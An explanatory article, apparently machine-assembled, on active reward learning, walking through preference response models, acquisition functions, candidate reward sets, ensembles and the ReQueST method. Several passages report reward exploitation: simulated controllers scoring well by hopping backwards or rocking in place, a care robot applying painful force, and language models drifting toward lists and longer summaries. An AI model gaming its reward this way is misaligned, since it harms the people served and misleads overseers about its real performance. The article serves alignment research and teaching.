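# Choosing which trajectories to ask about when learning a reward function

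## Learning a reward function by asking questions

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what the person does or says, instead of being given the goal as a formula. In active reward learning, the system also chooses which questions to ask. It shows the person two ways of doing a task, asks which is better, updates its estimate of what the person wants, and uses that estimate to choose the next pair. Researchers have applied the idea to robot arms, simulated cars, medical treatment choices and language models. People lose patience after answering a small fraction of the possible questions, so much of the research is about which ones are worth asking.

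A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one drive, one motion of a robot arm, or one response from a language model. A *reward function* gives each trajectory a number, which is meant to be higher for trajectories the person considers better. A system can use this function to search for trajectories that score well, or train until it produces them. If the number doesn't reflect what the person cares about, the system will still find a high-scoring trajectory, but not one the person wanted.

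### Why not write the rule down?

People, including experts, are bad at writing reward functions by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model drafts reward code, trains a controller on it, and revises the code based on the result. On simulated humanoid walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the reward written by the benchmark's designers. Human raters judged all nine unnatural, though there were only two raters. The researchers then scripted two controllers by hand that earned about as much, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

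*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already pointed out that designers make sure a reward works in the training scenarios they think of. When the system later encounters a scenario they didn't think of, the same reward leads to unwanted behavior.

One could instead ask people to score each trajectory or demonstrate a good one. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) argues that people cannot reliably put a number on a robot's motion, and that even experts struggle to steer an arm with many joints through an ideal motion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that comparing two language model responses is often much easier than writing the perfect response from scratch. A *query*, the question put to the person, is therefore usually about which of two trajectories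 is better.

### Features times weights

The simplest useful reward function is linear. It describes each trajectory by a list of measurements called features, written φ, and gives each feature a weight, written w:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Suppose a robot is carrying a mug of coffee past someone, and the two features that matter are its distance from the person and its speed. This task is similar to one in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). The system has the features of every trajectory but not the weights, so it keeps several *candidate reward functions*, which are the ones that could still be correct. The numbers in the table are invented.

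| | Clearance | Speed | Reward, clearance candidate (weights 3 and 1) | Reward, speed candidate (weights 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A, wide and slow | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Trajectory B, close and fast | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A minus B | +1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

The last row holds the *reward gap*, the difference in reward between the two trajectories under one reward function. A comparison can give information only about this gap. Liu and colleagues observe that adding the same constant to every reward leaves every comparison unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Features that are equal in A and B also cancel out. If both trajectories pass equally far from the laptop, the answer gives no information about how much that distance matters.

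According to Merker and colleagues, engineers can write the features by hand, a system can learn them, or a language model can propose them from a description of the task. When the trajectory is a piece of text, the features can be the thousands of numbers that a language model uses to represent it internally, and the weights are applied to them in the same way.

### How people answer

People are not perfectly consistent, and a system that treats every answer as certain will sooner or later rule out the truth. It therefore needs a *response model*, an assumed probability of each answer given a reward function. The usual one is

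P(the person prefers A) = σ(β × reward gap), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5. With β = 1, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, while roboticists tend to call it Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the same form can also model demonstrations, physical corrections and use of the off switch, if each is treated as a choice among options.

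The number β measures how consistent the answers are. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at large β they almost always pick the trajectory with the higher reward. As β goes to infinity, each answer becomes a hard constraint, which for linear rewards divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the commonly used form sets β to 1. Doubling all the weights and halving β predicts the same answers, so comparisons alone can't distinguish stronger preferences from more consistent answers. Estimation therefore requires fixing the scale, which the mug example does by setting β = 1.

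A single β is also crude because it assumes that the person considered everything they were shown. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β for each query, so a β of zero means the person ignored that feature when answering.

### One answer, one update

Start with the two candidates equally likely, at 0.50 each. The robot asks about A and B, and the person picks A. Under the clearance candidate the chance of that answer was σ(2) = 0.88; under the speed candidate it was σ(−1) = 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the chance it gave to the answer, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

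0.50 × 0.88 / (0.50 × 0.88 + 0.50 × 0.27) = 0.77

The probability of the clearance candidate rises from 0.50 to 0.77, and that of the speed candidate falls to 0.23. If the person had picked B, the clearance candidate's probability would have fallen to 0.14. Picking B would have shifted the belief more because B is very unlikely under the clearance candidate, while A is only somewhat unlikely under the speed candidate.

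If the system had instead assumed β = 3, the same pick of A would have raised the clearance candidate's probability to 0.95, and a pick of B would have lowered it to about 0.003. If the clearance candidate was correct and B was a mistake, that single answer would have led the system to nearly rule out the correct candidate. This is consistent with *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), which found that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference.

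### Why the choice of question matters

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the trolley problem as an illustration. A train is heading down one track, and its conductor can divert it onto another. One candidate reward function is consequentialist and counts the people harmed, however the harm comes about. The other is deontological and penalizes actively diverting the train into somebody, even to save more people.

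Suppose that in many training situations, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it than the other. The two reward functions agree in all of these situations, because both favour the empty track and both favour staying put when that harms fewer people. They assign the same probability to any given answer, so Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each function by the same number. The belief stays at 0.50 for each, however many of these questions the system asks.

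One rare situation separates them: more people on the current track, but still somebody on the other. A single question about it is worth more than any number of the common ones. And a system that only ever asks about what it has happened to see may never get round to it. (Reddy and colleagues built a method that makes up such hypothetical cases on purpose.)

### Two ways to score a question

A system chooses its questions by ranking the possible queries with a score called an *acquisition function*. A simple one is *disagreement*, which measures how much the candidate reward functions differ on a query, either in the rewards they give or in the answer they predict. Two other acquisition functions are defined more precisely.

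*Information gain* is the expected fall, in bits, in uncertainty about the reward function once the answer is known:

information gain(Q) = H(R) − E[H(R | answer)]

Here Q is the query, H is entropy (the standard measure of uncertainty), and E is the average over the person's possible answers, weighted by how likely the system thinks each one is. Entropy is 1 bit when two candidates are equally likely and zero when one is certain. In the mug example, asking about A and B would reduce entropy from 1 bit to 0.70 bits on average, so the information gain is 0.30 bits.

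*Decision value*, which decision theorists call the expected value of information, is the expected improvement in what the system will do:

decision value(Q) = E[max over x of E(R(x) | answer)] − max over x of E(R(x))

where x runs over the trajectories that the system could carry out. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, use this definition for systems that recommend products. Say the robot has to carry out either A or B. Before asking, A is better by 0.5 on average, so the robot would go with A. If the person picks A, nothing changes. If the person picks B, which has a probability of 0.43, the robot switches to B and expects to gain 0.58 by switching. The decision value is 0.43 × 0.58, or about 0.25 units of reward.

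The two scores can rank the same questions in opposite orders. Suppose the robot in the example also doesn't know whether the person wants the mug to pass to the left or the right of a laptop, and that this is independent of the first unknown. The reward gap between the two sides is +5 or −5, depending on which side the person prefers, so the answer would have almost no noise. Asking about the side has an information gain of 0.94 bits, three times that of the question about A and B. But if the robot will only ever work in a room with no laptop, the decision value is zero, because no answer changes what the robot does.

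Information gain was not designed to measure whether an answer affects a decision. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed it for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of using it to choose clarifying questions for AI assistants, because a question can have high information gain even when its answer has no bearing on the task.

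There is some evidence that the difference also appears outside toy examples. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for choosing which pairs of patient outcomes to ask clinicians to compare, using partly synthetic data from a Parkinson's disease cohort with 13 clinical outcomes. For the same number of questions, picking the comparisons most informative about which treatment is better led to lower *regret* than existing criteria, including information gain about the whole preference rule. Regret is the reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. If the speed candidate is correct and the robot carries out A, its regret is 1. The method's score is still an information gain, but about the treatment effect that decides the choice, so it falls between the two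 formulas.

Not everyone uses decision value, mostly because it is hard to compute. The system has to work out what it would do next for each possible answer. Reddy and colleagues treat decision value as the ideal, but they call it intractable for realistic domains and use substitutes instead.

### The loop, and a worry about it

Put together, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Set up the candidate reward functions.
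2. Generate possible queries.
3. Score them with an acquisition function.
4. Ask the person the best one.
5. Update the candidates' probabilities with the answer.
6. Stop when another question is no longer worth the person's time; otherwise go back to generating queries.
7. Check whether the learned reward function leads to behaviour that the person wants.

The system usually plans only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general, as Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) note in *Asking Easy Questions*. It asks the best next question, updates on the answer, and scores the possible questions again. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) runs the same loop with neural networks instead of linear reward functions.

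The worry is that scoring pairs by disagreement about rewards may favour *extreme cases*, pairs at the edge of the possible range, such as a mug skimming past somebody's face against a mug carried round the far wall. In a linear model, increasing the difference between two trajectories increases every candidate's reward gap in proportion, and so also increases the differences between those gaps. The person can answer an extreme question at once, but the answer may do very little to settle the *intermediate cases* that make up most of the robot's work. In these cases the robot has to decide, for example, whether another ten centimetres of clearance is worth two more seconds, and plausible reward functions may give opposite choices by small margins. In the trolley illustration, however, the unusual question was the only one that helped.

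## Setting up the candidate reward functions

The robot with the mug had two candidate reward functions, few enough to update by hand. A working system needs a set that is broad enough to include a reward function close to what the person wants, but quick enough to update between questions. The set also limits which questions the system will ask, because an acquisition function measures only the differences between candidates in the set.

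### Writing out a list

The simplest approach is to list a finite number of candidate reward functions and assign each a probability. Bayes' rule then gives exact posterior probabilities, but the list can include only a small fraction of the possible reward functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) used a million reward functions over 20 features, with weights drawn at random between −9 and 9. Even that is a sparse sample, since allowing only two values for each of the 20 weights gives about a million combinations.

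The paper's method also changes the question. The person looks at the behaviour each reward function produces and chooses among the functions, and the system infers the true reward function from that choice. In the paper's example, an assistant books flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Those amounts and the ticket prices come from the paper, and the other details are invented to fit them.

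| Ticket price | Layovers | Overnight | Full cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | $14 |
| $7 | 0 | Yes | $10 |
| $8 | 1 | No | $13 |

Alice starts with a reward function that penalizes only the price, and the assistant picks the $6 flight. She notices the layover and adds a penalty of 5 for each one. The assistant now picks the $7 flight, which is the best of the three, so she stops. She has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, so on the next booking the assistant buys a cheap overnight ticket that she didn't want.

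Alice's finished reward function shows only that the $7 flight is best. That holds whenever she would pay less than $6 to avoid flying overnight, even if she would pay nothing. To learn more, the system must have her compare flights that are not the best. The system offers her two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One penalizes only the price and picks the $6 flight. The other adds a $3 penalty for flying overnight and picks the $8 flight. Alice chooses the second, because the $8 flight costs her $13 in all and the $6 flight costs her $14. Both flights have one layover, so avoiding the overnight leg must be worth more than $2 to her. Her overnight penalty is therefore between $2 and $6.

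The full procedure allows for mistakes, so it shifts probabilities instead of ruling penalties out:

1. Draw the list of possible true reward functions and make them equally likely.
2. Draw a smaller pool of reward functions to offer the person, and compute in advance how the system would behave under each.
3. Build a query by starting with one member of the pool and repeatedly adding the member that most increases the information gain.
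4. Let the person pick one.
5. Apply Bayes' rule to the list, with the chance of each pick proportional to exp(β × the true reward of the resulting behaviour).

Step 2 does all the planning, so the designer doesn't wait for it between questions. In simulation, as few as five small queries led to lower regret in new environments than offering the designer every reward function at once. Choosing the queries by information gain helped further. However, Mindermann and colleagues didn't test the method with real users, and they point out that people may struggle to choose between two reward functions that lead to very different kinds of bad behaviour.

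### Sampling the weights

A system can also draw candidates from the *posterior*, the probability distribution over reward functions given the answers so far. Merker and colleagues do this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which starts at some set of weights and proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the new weights are more probable given the answers, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new weights' probability divided by the current weights' probability. After enough steps, the weights it has visited are distributed in proportion to the posterior. Every update requires many steps, and the number grows quickly with the number of weights.

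Some methods for linear rewards treat every answer as a hard constraint. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) shows that these methods are highly vulnerable to false answers unless they include some protection.

The starting belief matters too, especially when the person will answer only a few questions. Suppose the robot starts from demonstrations, and the person giving them watched the laptop but forgot about their own distance from the mug. The samples may then make the robot overconfident about the weight on that distance, and it will waste its early queries undoing the error. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) detects neglected features by how much they vary between demonstrations, since a feature that the person consistently optimized varies little. Merker and colleagues use this to correct the starting belief. They fit a Gaussian to the samples, keep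 its information about the well-taught features, flatten it for the neglected ones, and hold the weights of irrelevant features near zero. In simulation, this beat the uncorrected start by up to 30.8% when queries were few.

### Rewards that peak in the middle

A linear reward function can favour more or less of a feature, but not a moderate amount. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that plays mini-golf. The robot controls the speed and angle of its shot, and each person privately scores eight targets. Under any linear reward function, the best shot lies near a corner of the robot's range, so no linear candidate can favour a target in the middle.

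The linear system also asked only about shots near the boundary, even though it chose its queries by information gain. So extreme questions can result from the set of candidate reward functions as well as from the score used to choose queries. A different score might have led to questions about the middle, but no linear candidate could have ranked the middle highest.

Their alternative is a *Gaussian process*. It has no fixed list of weights. The designer instead specifies how closely the rewards of two trajectories should be related, based on the distance between their features:

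similarity = exp(−θ × squared distance between the features)

Trajectories with the same features have similarity 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as their features move apart, at a rate set by θ. An answer about one shot therefore also changes the estimated reward of similar shots. The full formula also fixes the reward of one arbitrary trajectory at zero, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The posterior after comparisons is not Gaussian, so Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian centred on its peak.

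Ten people each answered 15 questions per method. The Gaussian process with chosen queries predicted 74% of their answers to test questions, compared with 62% for both the linear model and a Gaussian process with random queries. On a nine-point scale, people rated its best shot 6.9 on average and the linear model's 3.4. The study was small, but the differences were statistically significant. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it. Having many features requires too much computation to use the thousands of numbers with which a language model represents a text.

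### Training an ensemble

With neural networks, the usual approach is to train several reward models on the same answers and treat each one as a candidate. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) starts each model as a copy of the same pretrained language model, replaces the final layer with its own random one that outputs a reward, and trains the whole network on the comparisons. Each comparison is either counted twice or left out, with equal probability, separately for each model. The spread across the models is used in place of a posterior, but it may be too wide or too narrow.

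Full copies of a reward model take up a lot of space. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models built on a language model with about 2 billion parameters took roughly 90 GB, while one shared network with ten small final layers took 9.34 GB. However, reward models that share a network this way can differ only in their final layers.

Older evidence also suggests that this sort of sharing matters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each copy. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time. Models from the same run tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers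 also used ensembles of five reward models to select summaries. A larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the baseline's 90% of the time when the ensemble's members came from different pretraining runs, 87.3% when they came from the same run, and 85.3% on average when a single model made the selection. Much of the useful variety thus came from pretraining, which takes the most compute to repeat.

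### Filtering in a small subspace

Preference EKF, the method introduced in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trains one network and keeps a probability distribution over a small part of its weight space. The main experiments use a network with more than 4,000 weights. A Gaussian over all of them would need a covariance matrix with more than 16 million entries to record how uncertain the weights are and how they vary together. Using 200 numbers in place of the weights reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries.

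To find those 200 numbers, the method trains the network on eight labelled comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, extracts the directions in which the snapshots vary most. Every candidate then has the form

θ = Az + θ*

where θ holds all the network's weights, θ* is the last snapshot, A holds the 200 directions, and z holds the distance to move along each. The belief is a Gaussian over z, with mean μ and covariance Σ. An extended Kalman filter, a method engineers have long used for tracking moving objects, updates it after each answer:

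1. Add a little uncertainty to Σ, so that the belief never becomes too rigid.
2. Use the network at μ to predict ŷ, the probability that the person prefers A.
3. Compute H, the rate at which ŷ changes as z changes. It equals ŷ(1 − ŷ) times the rate at which the reward gap changes.
4. Compute the gain K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + V), where V is the assumed noise in the answers.
5. Add K(y − ŷ) to μ, where y is 1 if the person picked A and 0 otherwise, and shrink Σ along the direction that the answer informed.

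As an invented example with a single direction, let μ = 0 and Σ = V = 0.07, and suppose the reward gap rises by 2 for each unit of z. If the predicted gap is zero, then ŷ = 0.5, H = 0.5 and K = 0.4. When the person picks A, μ moves to 0.2 and the variance falls to 0.056. If the predicted gap is instead 5, H is only 0.013. When the person picks B in this case, μ moves by about 0.013, whereas exact Bayesian updating would move it by about 0.14. The filter therefore responds least to answers that contradict a confident prediction, and those answers can be the best sign that all the candidates are wrong.

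To get candidates, the system draws values of z from the Gaussian and converts each into a full set of weights. A hundred candidates take little more computation than five, because the system doesn't train each one separately. It then uses the candidates' predictions to compute the information gain of each possible query.

The researchers compared Preference EKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty:

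- an ensemble of five networks
- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network
- a Laplace approximation around one trained network
- sampling the weights of the last layer only

The experiments used 12 simulated control tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. After the first eight answers, each method received 60 more simulated answers, of which roughly 5–15% were wrong. The table shows how well each method predicted held-out answers over the course of learning, measured by the area under the log-likelihood curve.

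| Method | Gain from choosing queries instead of asking at random | Preference EKF's lead over it, both choosing queries |
|---|---|---|
| Preference EKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | |
| Ensemble | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

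Preference EKF took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for last-layer sampling, and was roughly five times as fast as the ensemble. It was faster mostly because it processes only the newest answer, while the others reprocess all of them. It still did best when every method used just five candidates, so its lead isn't explained by using more candidates.

In the first row of the table, choosing queries carefully did not significantly improve on random queries for the method that did best overall. On real answers from many different people, no method predicted well, and none benefited from choosing queries carefully. The researchers suggest that the crowd held conflicting preferences, which a Gaussian can't represent because it has only one peak. It is also unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of a large language model.

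### Differences that no answer can settle

Some candidates would survive even unlimited questioning. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which ones. Suppose a candidate gives the robot 10 extra points whenever it enters the kitchen and takes 10 away whenever it leaves. Over a complete trip that starts and ends outside, the changes cancel, so no comparison of such trips can reveal them. The general form, called *potential shaping*, attaches a number Φ to each state and adds

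γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step, where γ is a factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The terms cancel from one step to the next and leave only the value at the start. If Φ is the same at every possible starting point, all the reward gaps stay as they were.

Under the usual response model, comparisons of complete trajectories can't detect this kind of shaping or determine the reward for any step that the system can never reach. Comparisons of fragments reveal more, because a clip that ends in the kitchen keeps its 10 points. Noise in the answers also helps, because how often a person picks A over B reveals the size of the reward gap. A perfectly consistent person shows only which one has the higher reward. That may not be enough when the outcomes of actions are uncertain and the system has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely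 large loss.

Potential shaping is harmless because it never changes which behaviour is best. Rewards for unreachable steps are harmless only while the system stays in the environment it was trained in. For example, if a robot trained in a room without a laptop, its learned reward function could assign any reward to steps involving a laptop, and nothing in training would have corrected it.

The members of an ensemble can assign different rewards even when they agree about every comparison, and this harmless difference can look like uncertainty. It arises because comparisons don't determine the level of a reward, so each member can learn a different constant for the responses to a given prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. Some acquisition functions go further and treat candidate reward functions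 that lead to the same behaviour as one.

### When the right candidate is missing

A more serious problem arises when no candidate is close to the truth. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down to make it carry cups close to the table. The robot's candidates have no feature for height above the table. A standard method will still treat the push as evidence about the features they do have, because it assumes that one of the candidates is right.

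Uncertainty can even fall as this happens. When Mindermann and colleagues simulated a person whose true reward was non-linear but gave the system only linear candidates, the system ended up with low uncertainty and high regret.

Ensembles can fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against their ensembles and found five bad habits that every member rewarded. For example, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to about 50%, and summaries doubled in length. Because the members agreed, disagreement could not have flagged these outputs. The researchers attribute this to ensembles underestimating uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This complicates the worry about extreme cases, since neural networks may agree about the extremes on which linear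 candidates differ most.

If every candidate gave a low probability to the person's answer, that may mean none of them is right. The updated probabilities don't show this, because Bayes' rule rescales them to sum to one however badly the candidates predicted the answer. The number it divides by does show it, since that is the probability the candidates together gave to the answer. In the mug example, it was 0.57 for a pick of A. A system can record this number after each question and compare the results with what it expected. Suppose every candidate gives A a probability of at least 0.88 in each of ten queries, and the person picks B in four of them. If one of the candidates were right, that would happen at most about 2% of the time.

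Bobu and colleagues build a similar check into the update by estimating β together with the reward function. If the answers look close to random under every candidate, the estimate of β falls, and the robot learns less from them. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) tested an earlier version in a user study and found that it reduced unintended learning. A low β could also just mean that the person is careless. Repeating a few questions would help distinguish carelessness from a missing feature, because careless answers will vary, while someone who cares about a missing feature should keep giving the same surprising answer.

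The check can fail in active learning, because acquisition functions tend to pick queries on which the candidates disagree, and neither answer to such a query is very surprising. A system that asks only these queries may never collect the evidence that all its candidates are wrong, so it should also ask about some pairs on which they agree. Even then, Bobu and colleagues warn that a flexible set usually contains some candidate that explains any single input, and that it may take many inputs before no candidate fits them all.

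## Generating the trajectories to choose among

An acquisition function can rank only the queries that the system generates. If every recording of the mug robot shows it passing people two metres away, a system that draws its queries from those recordings can't ask whether one metre would be enough. Trajectories usually come from recorded data, random actions, the system's current behaviour, or an optimiser that constructs them specifically for queries.

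### Recorded data and random actions

Recorded data is easy to get, and asking about it puts nobody at risk. The basic method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) is to sample many pairs of short clips from the trajectories, have an ensemble predict which clip the person will prefer in each pair, and ask about the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

Choosing carefully among the clips may add little, though. *LEMUR* (2026) compared random pairs with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Choosing by uncertainty helped only modestly, and the amount of behaviour each query covered mattered much more than which clips it contained.

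Clips from different stages of a task are hard to compare, such as one of a robot reaching for a mug and one of it setting the mug down, even if both go well. *STAIR* (2025) therefore estimates how far apart two clips are in the course of the task. It favours pairs that are from the same stage and on which the reward model is uncertain.

Random actions need no recordings, and they can reach states that careful behaviour avoids. But most random behaviour is too poor to give useful comparisons. If a robot arm flails about in both clips without touching the door it should open, there is little reason to prefer either. In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have a language model write short programs for the task, then run them with different settings from different starting positions. The resulting trajectories serve as reference points for judging the random ones and don't have to be good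 themselves.

The same method also edits trajectories. When one trajectory in a pair is clearly better, a language model makes a copy of it and spoils one important step, for example by delaying the gripper slightly. The rest stays almost the same, so the reward model can learn that this step made the difference. In tests on two robot arm tasks, leaving out the programs slowed early learning but hardly changed final performance, while leaving out the edited copies lowered it significantly. AI models gave all the answers in these tests, so it is unclear how well people would judge such pairs.

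### How ReQueST builds a trajectory

Reddy and colleagues built ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) to generate hypothetical cases like the trolley problem.

ReQueST first needs a generative model, which can produce new trajectories and estimate how likely any given trajectory is. The model can learn from trajectories that random actions produced, with no person involved. It has the form

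p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where τ is the trajectory, s₀, s₁ and so on are its states, and a₀, a₁ and so on are its actions. The first factor measures how plausible the starting state is. Each of the others measures how plausible the next state is, given the current state and action. No factor measures how likely the actions themselves are, so an unusual decision carries no penalty if its consequences are realistic.

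The system then searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the trajectory would be as a query, and λ sets how much realism counts. The system repeatedly works out how small changes to the states and actions would affect the total, and adjusts them in the direction that increases it. When the states are images, it adjusts a short list of numbers from which a neural network reconstructs the image. This takes less computation than adjusting the pixels and keeps the images more realistic.

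Suppose an ordinary trajectory for the mug robot has J = 1 and log p = −10, and another, in which the robot slides sideways through a chair, has J = 3 and log p = −50. At λ = 0, only J counts, so the impossible trajectory scores higher. At λ = 0.1, the ordinary trajectory scores higher, with a total of 0 against −2. The choice switches at λ = 0.05.

ReQueST has four versions of J, and it generates a separate trajectory for each:

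- Ensemble uncertainty is the average divergence between each reward model's predictions and the ensemble's average prediction.
- Highest predicted reward is the sum of the predicted rewards along the trajectory. It can expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates highly, before a deployed system exploits the mistake.
- Lowest predicted reward is the same sum with its sign reversed. It adds examples of unsafe behaviour, which may be rare in ordinary data.
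- Novelty is the distance from the trajectories that already have labels. It is most useful early on, when the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are still poor.

Reddy and colleagues treat all of these except lowest predicted reward as rough substitutes for decision value. They include lowest predicted reward because it helped in practice.

The person labels each step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, though the method could also use comparisons between trajectories. An ensemble of four networks learns to predict the labels, and the system converts the predictions into rewards. In the navigation experiment, for example, a good step earns 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. The system retrains the ensemble after each round of four trajectories, and the process continues until the person is satisfied with the reward model.

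### What the experiments found

The experiments used simulated users, who labelled trajectories according to a known reward function, and repeated each test with three random seeds. There were three tasks:

- MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test contained only 0 to 4.
- 2D navigation, in which an agent moves across a square to a goal while avoiding a trap. It started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during the test.
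- Car Racing, a video game that shows the track from above. The training and test environments were the same.

The baselines asked only about trajectories from the training environment. One generated them by pursuing the rewards it had learned so far, and the other by acting at random. In the navigation test, neither baseline ever succeeded, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's agent never entered the trap, and its reward model correctly classified every unsafe state. ReQueST also beat the baselines on the other two tasks.

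The navigation result was close to guaranteed, however, because the baselines rarely came near the trap during training, whereas ReQueST could ask about any point on the map. When the navigation test started from the same place as training, or the MNIST test used the training digits, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and in some comparisons it did worse. Car Racing is better evidence for the method, because ReQueST beat the baselines there even though the test environment was the same as the training one. The researchers attribute this to the baselines' queries, which were too similar to each other and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

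In another comparison, the baseline sampled random trajectories from the generative model. ReQueST needed fewer labels than this baseline in MNIST and navigation, and performed significantly better in Car Racing. So its advantage came partly from the four objectives, not only from having a model of the environment.

The best value of λ depended on the task. An intermediate value worked best for MNIST. Navigation needed λ = 0, which let the system place the agent directly in the trap. In Car Racing, fully feasible queries (λ = ∞) worked best. The system chooses only the actions in these queries, and the model predicts the resulting states. When the system could also adjust the states, its Car Racing queries were incomprehensible even at high values of λ. The researchers had to start each query from a real state and limit how later states could differ from the model's predictions.

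A comprehensible query can still mislead the reward model if it shows something impossible. *RENEW* (2026) describes an agent in a maze whose learned simulator lets it teleport through walls. A person comparing trajectories may prefer the one where the agent teleports because it reaches the goal sooner, and the reward model then learns to favour behaviour that can't happen. The paper proposes asking people which trajectory is physically plausible and using their answers to correct the simulator. ReQueST may be especially prone to this problem when it maximises predicted reward, since errors in the simulator can create shortcuts to high-reward states.

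### Where the queries fell

Reddy and colleagues also examined the queries each objective produced and tested the effect of removing one objective at a time. The Car Racing column is for fully feasible queries.

| Objective | Queries in navigation | Queries in Car Racing | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble uncertainty | Along the boundaries of the goal and the trap | Car drives to the edge of the road and slows down | Worse results in MNIST and navigation |
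| Highest predicted reward | Beyond the goal at first, later inside it | Car drives along the road and turns | No harm in navigation |
| Lowest predicted reward | Inside the trap | Car leaves the road as quickly as possible | The largest loss in Car Racing |
| Novelty | In the corners of the map | Car stays still | In MNIST, worse results at first but better ones later; no harm in navigation |

The first of the highest-reward queries landed in the upper right corner of the map, past the goal. The reward model had started from a few labelled demonstrations in which the agent moved up and to the right through neutral states until it reached the goal. It extrapolated that going even further in that direction would be good too. After the simulated user labelled these queries neutral, later ones landed inside the goal. An agent deployed without any queries might have headed for the corner.

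Uncertainty queries helped refine the shapes of the goal and the trap, and their positions show that selecting for disagreement about labels doesn't always produce extreme cases. Novelty queries went to the edges of the map, where they helped establish that neither region extended into the corners. In MNIST, novelty queries became repetitive, because images that were far from earlier ones by the system's measure of distance still looked like the same few digits. That may be why removing the novelty objective helped once the system had collected enough labels.

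### Trying it with people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors instead of simulated users. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena, which it saw in first person. In one version it could fall off the edge, and in another it had to avoid touching certain blocks.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena so that the system could learn to simulate it. Labelling took another ten hours. A contractor watched each clip and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions in the learned simulator. The system then optimised another 200 clips, half for the highest predicted reward and half for the lowest, but none for uncertainty or novelty.

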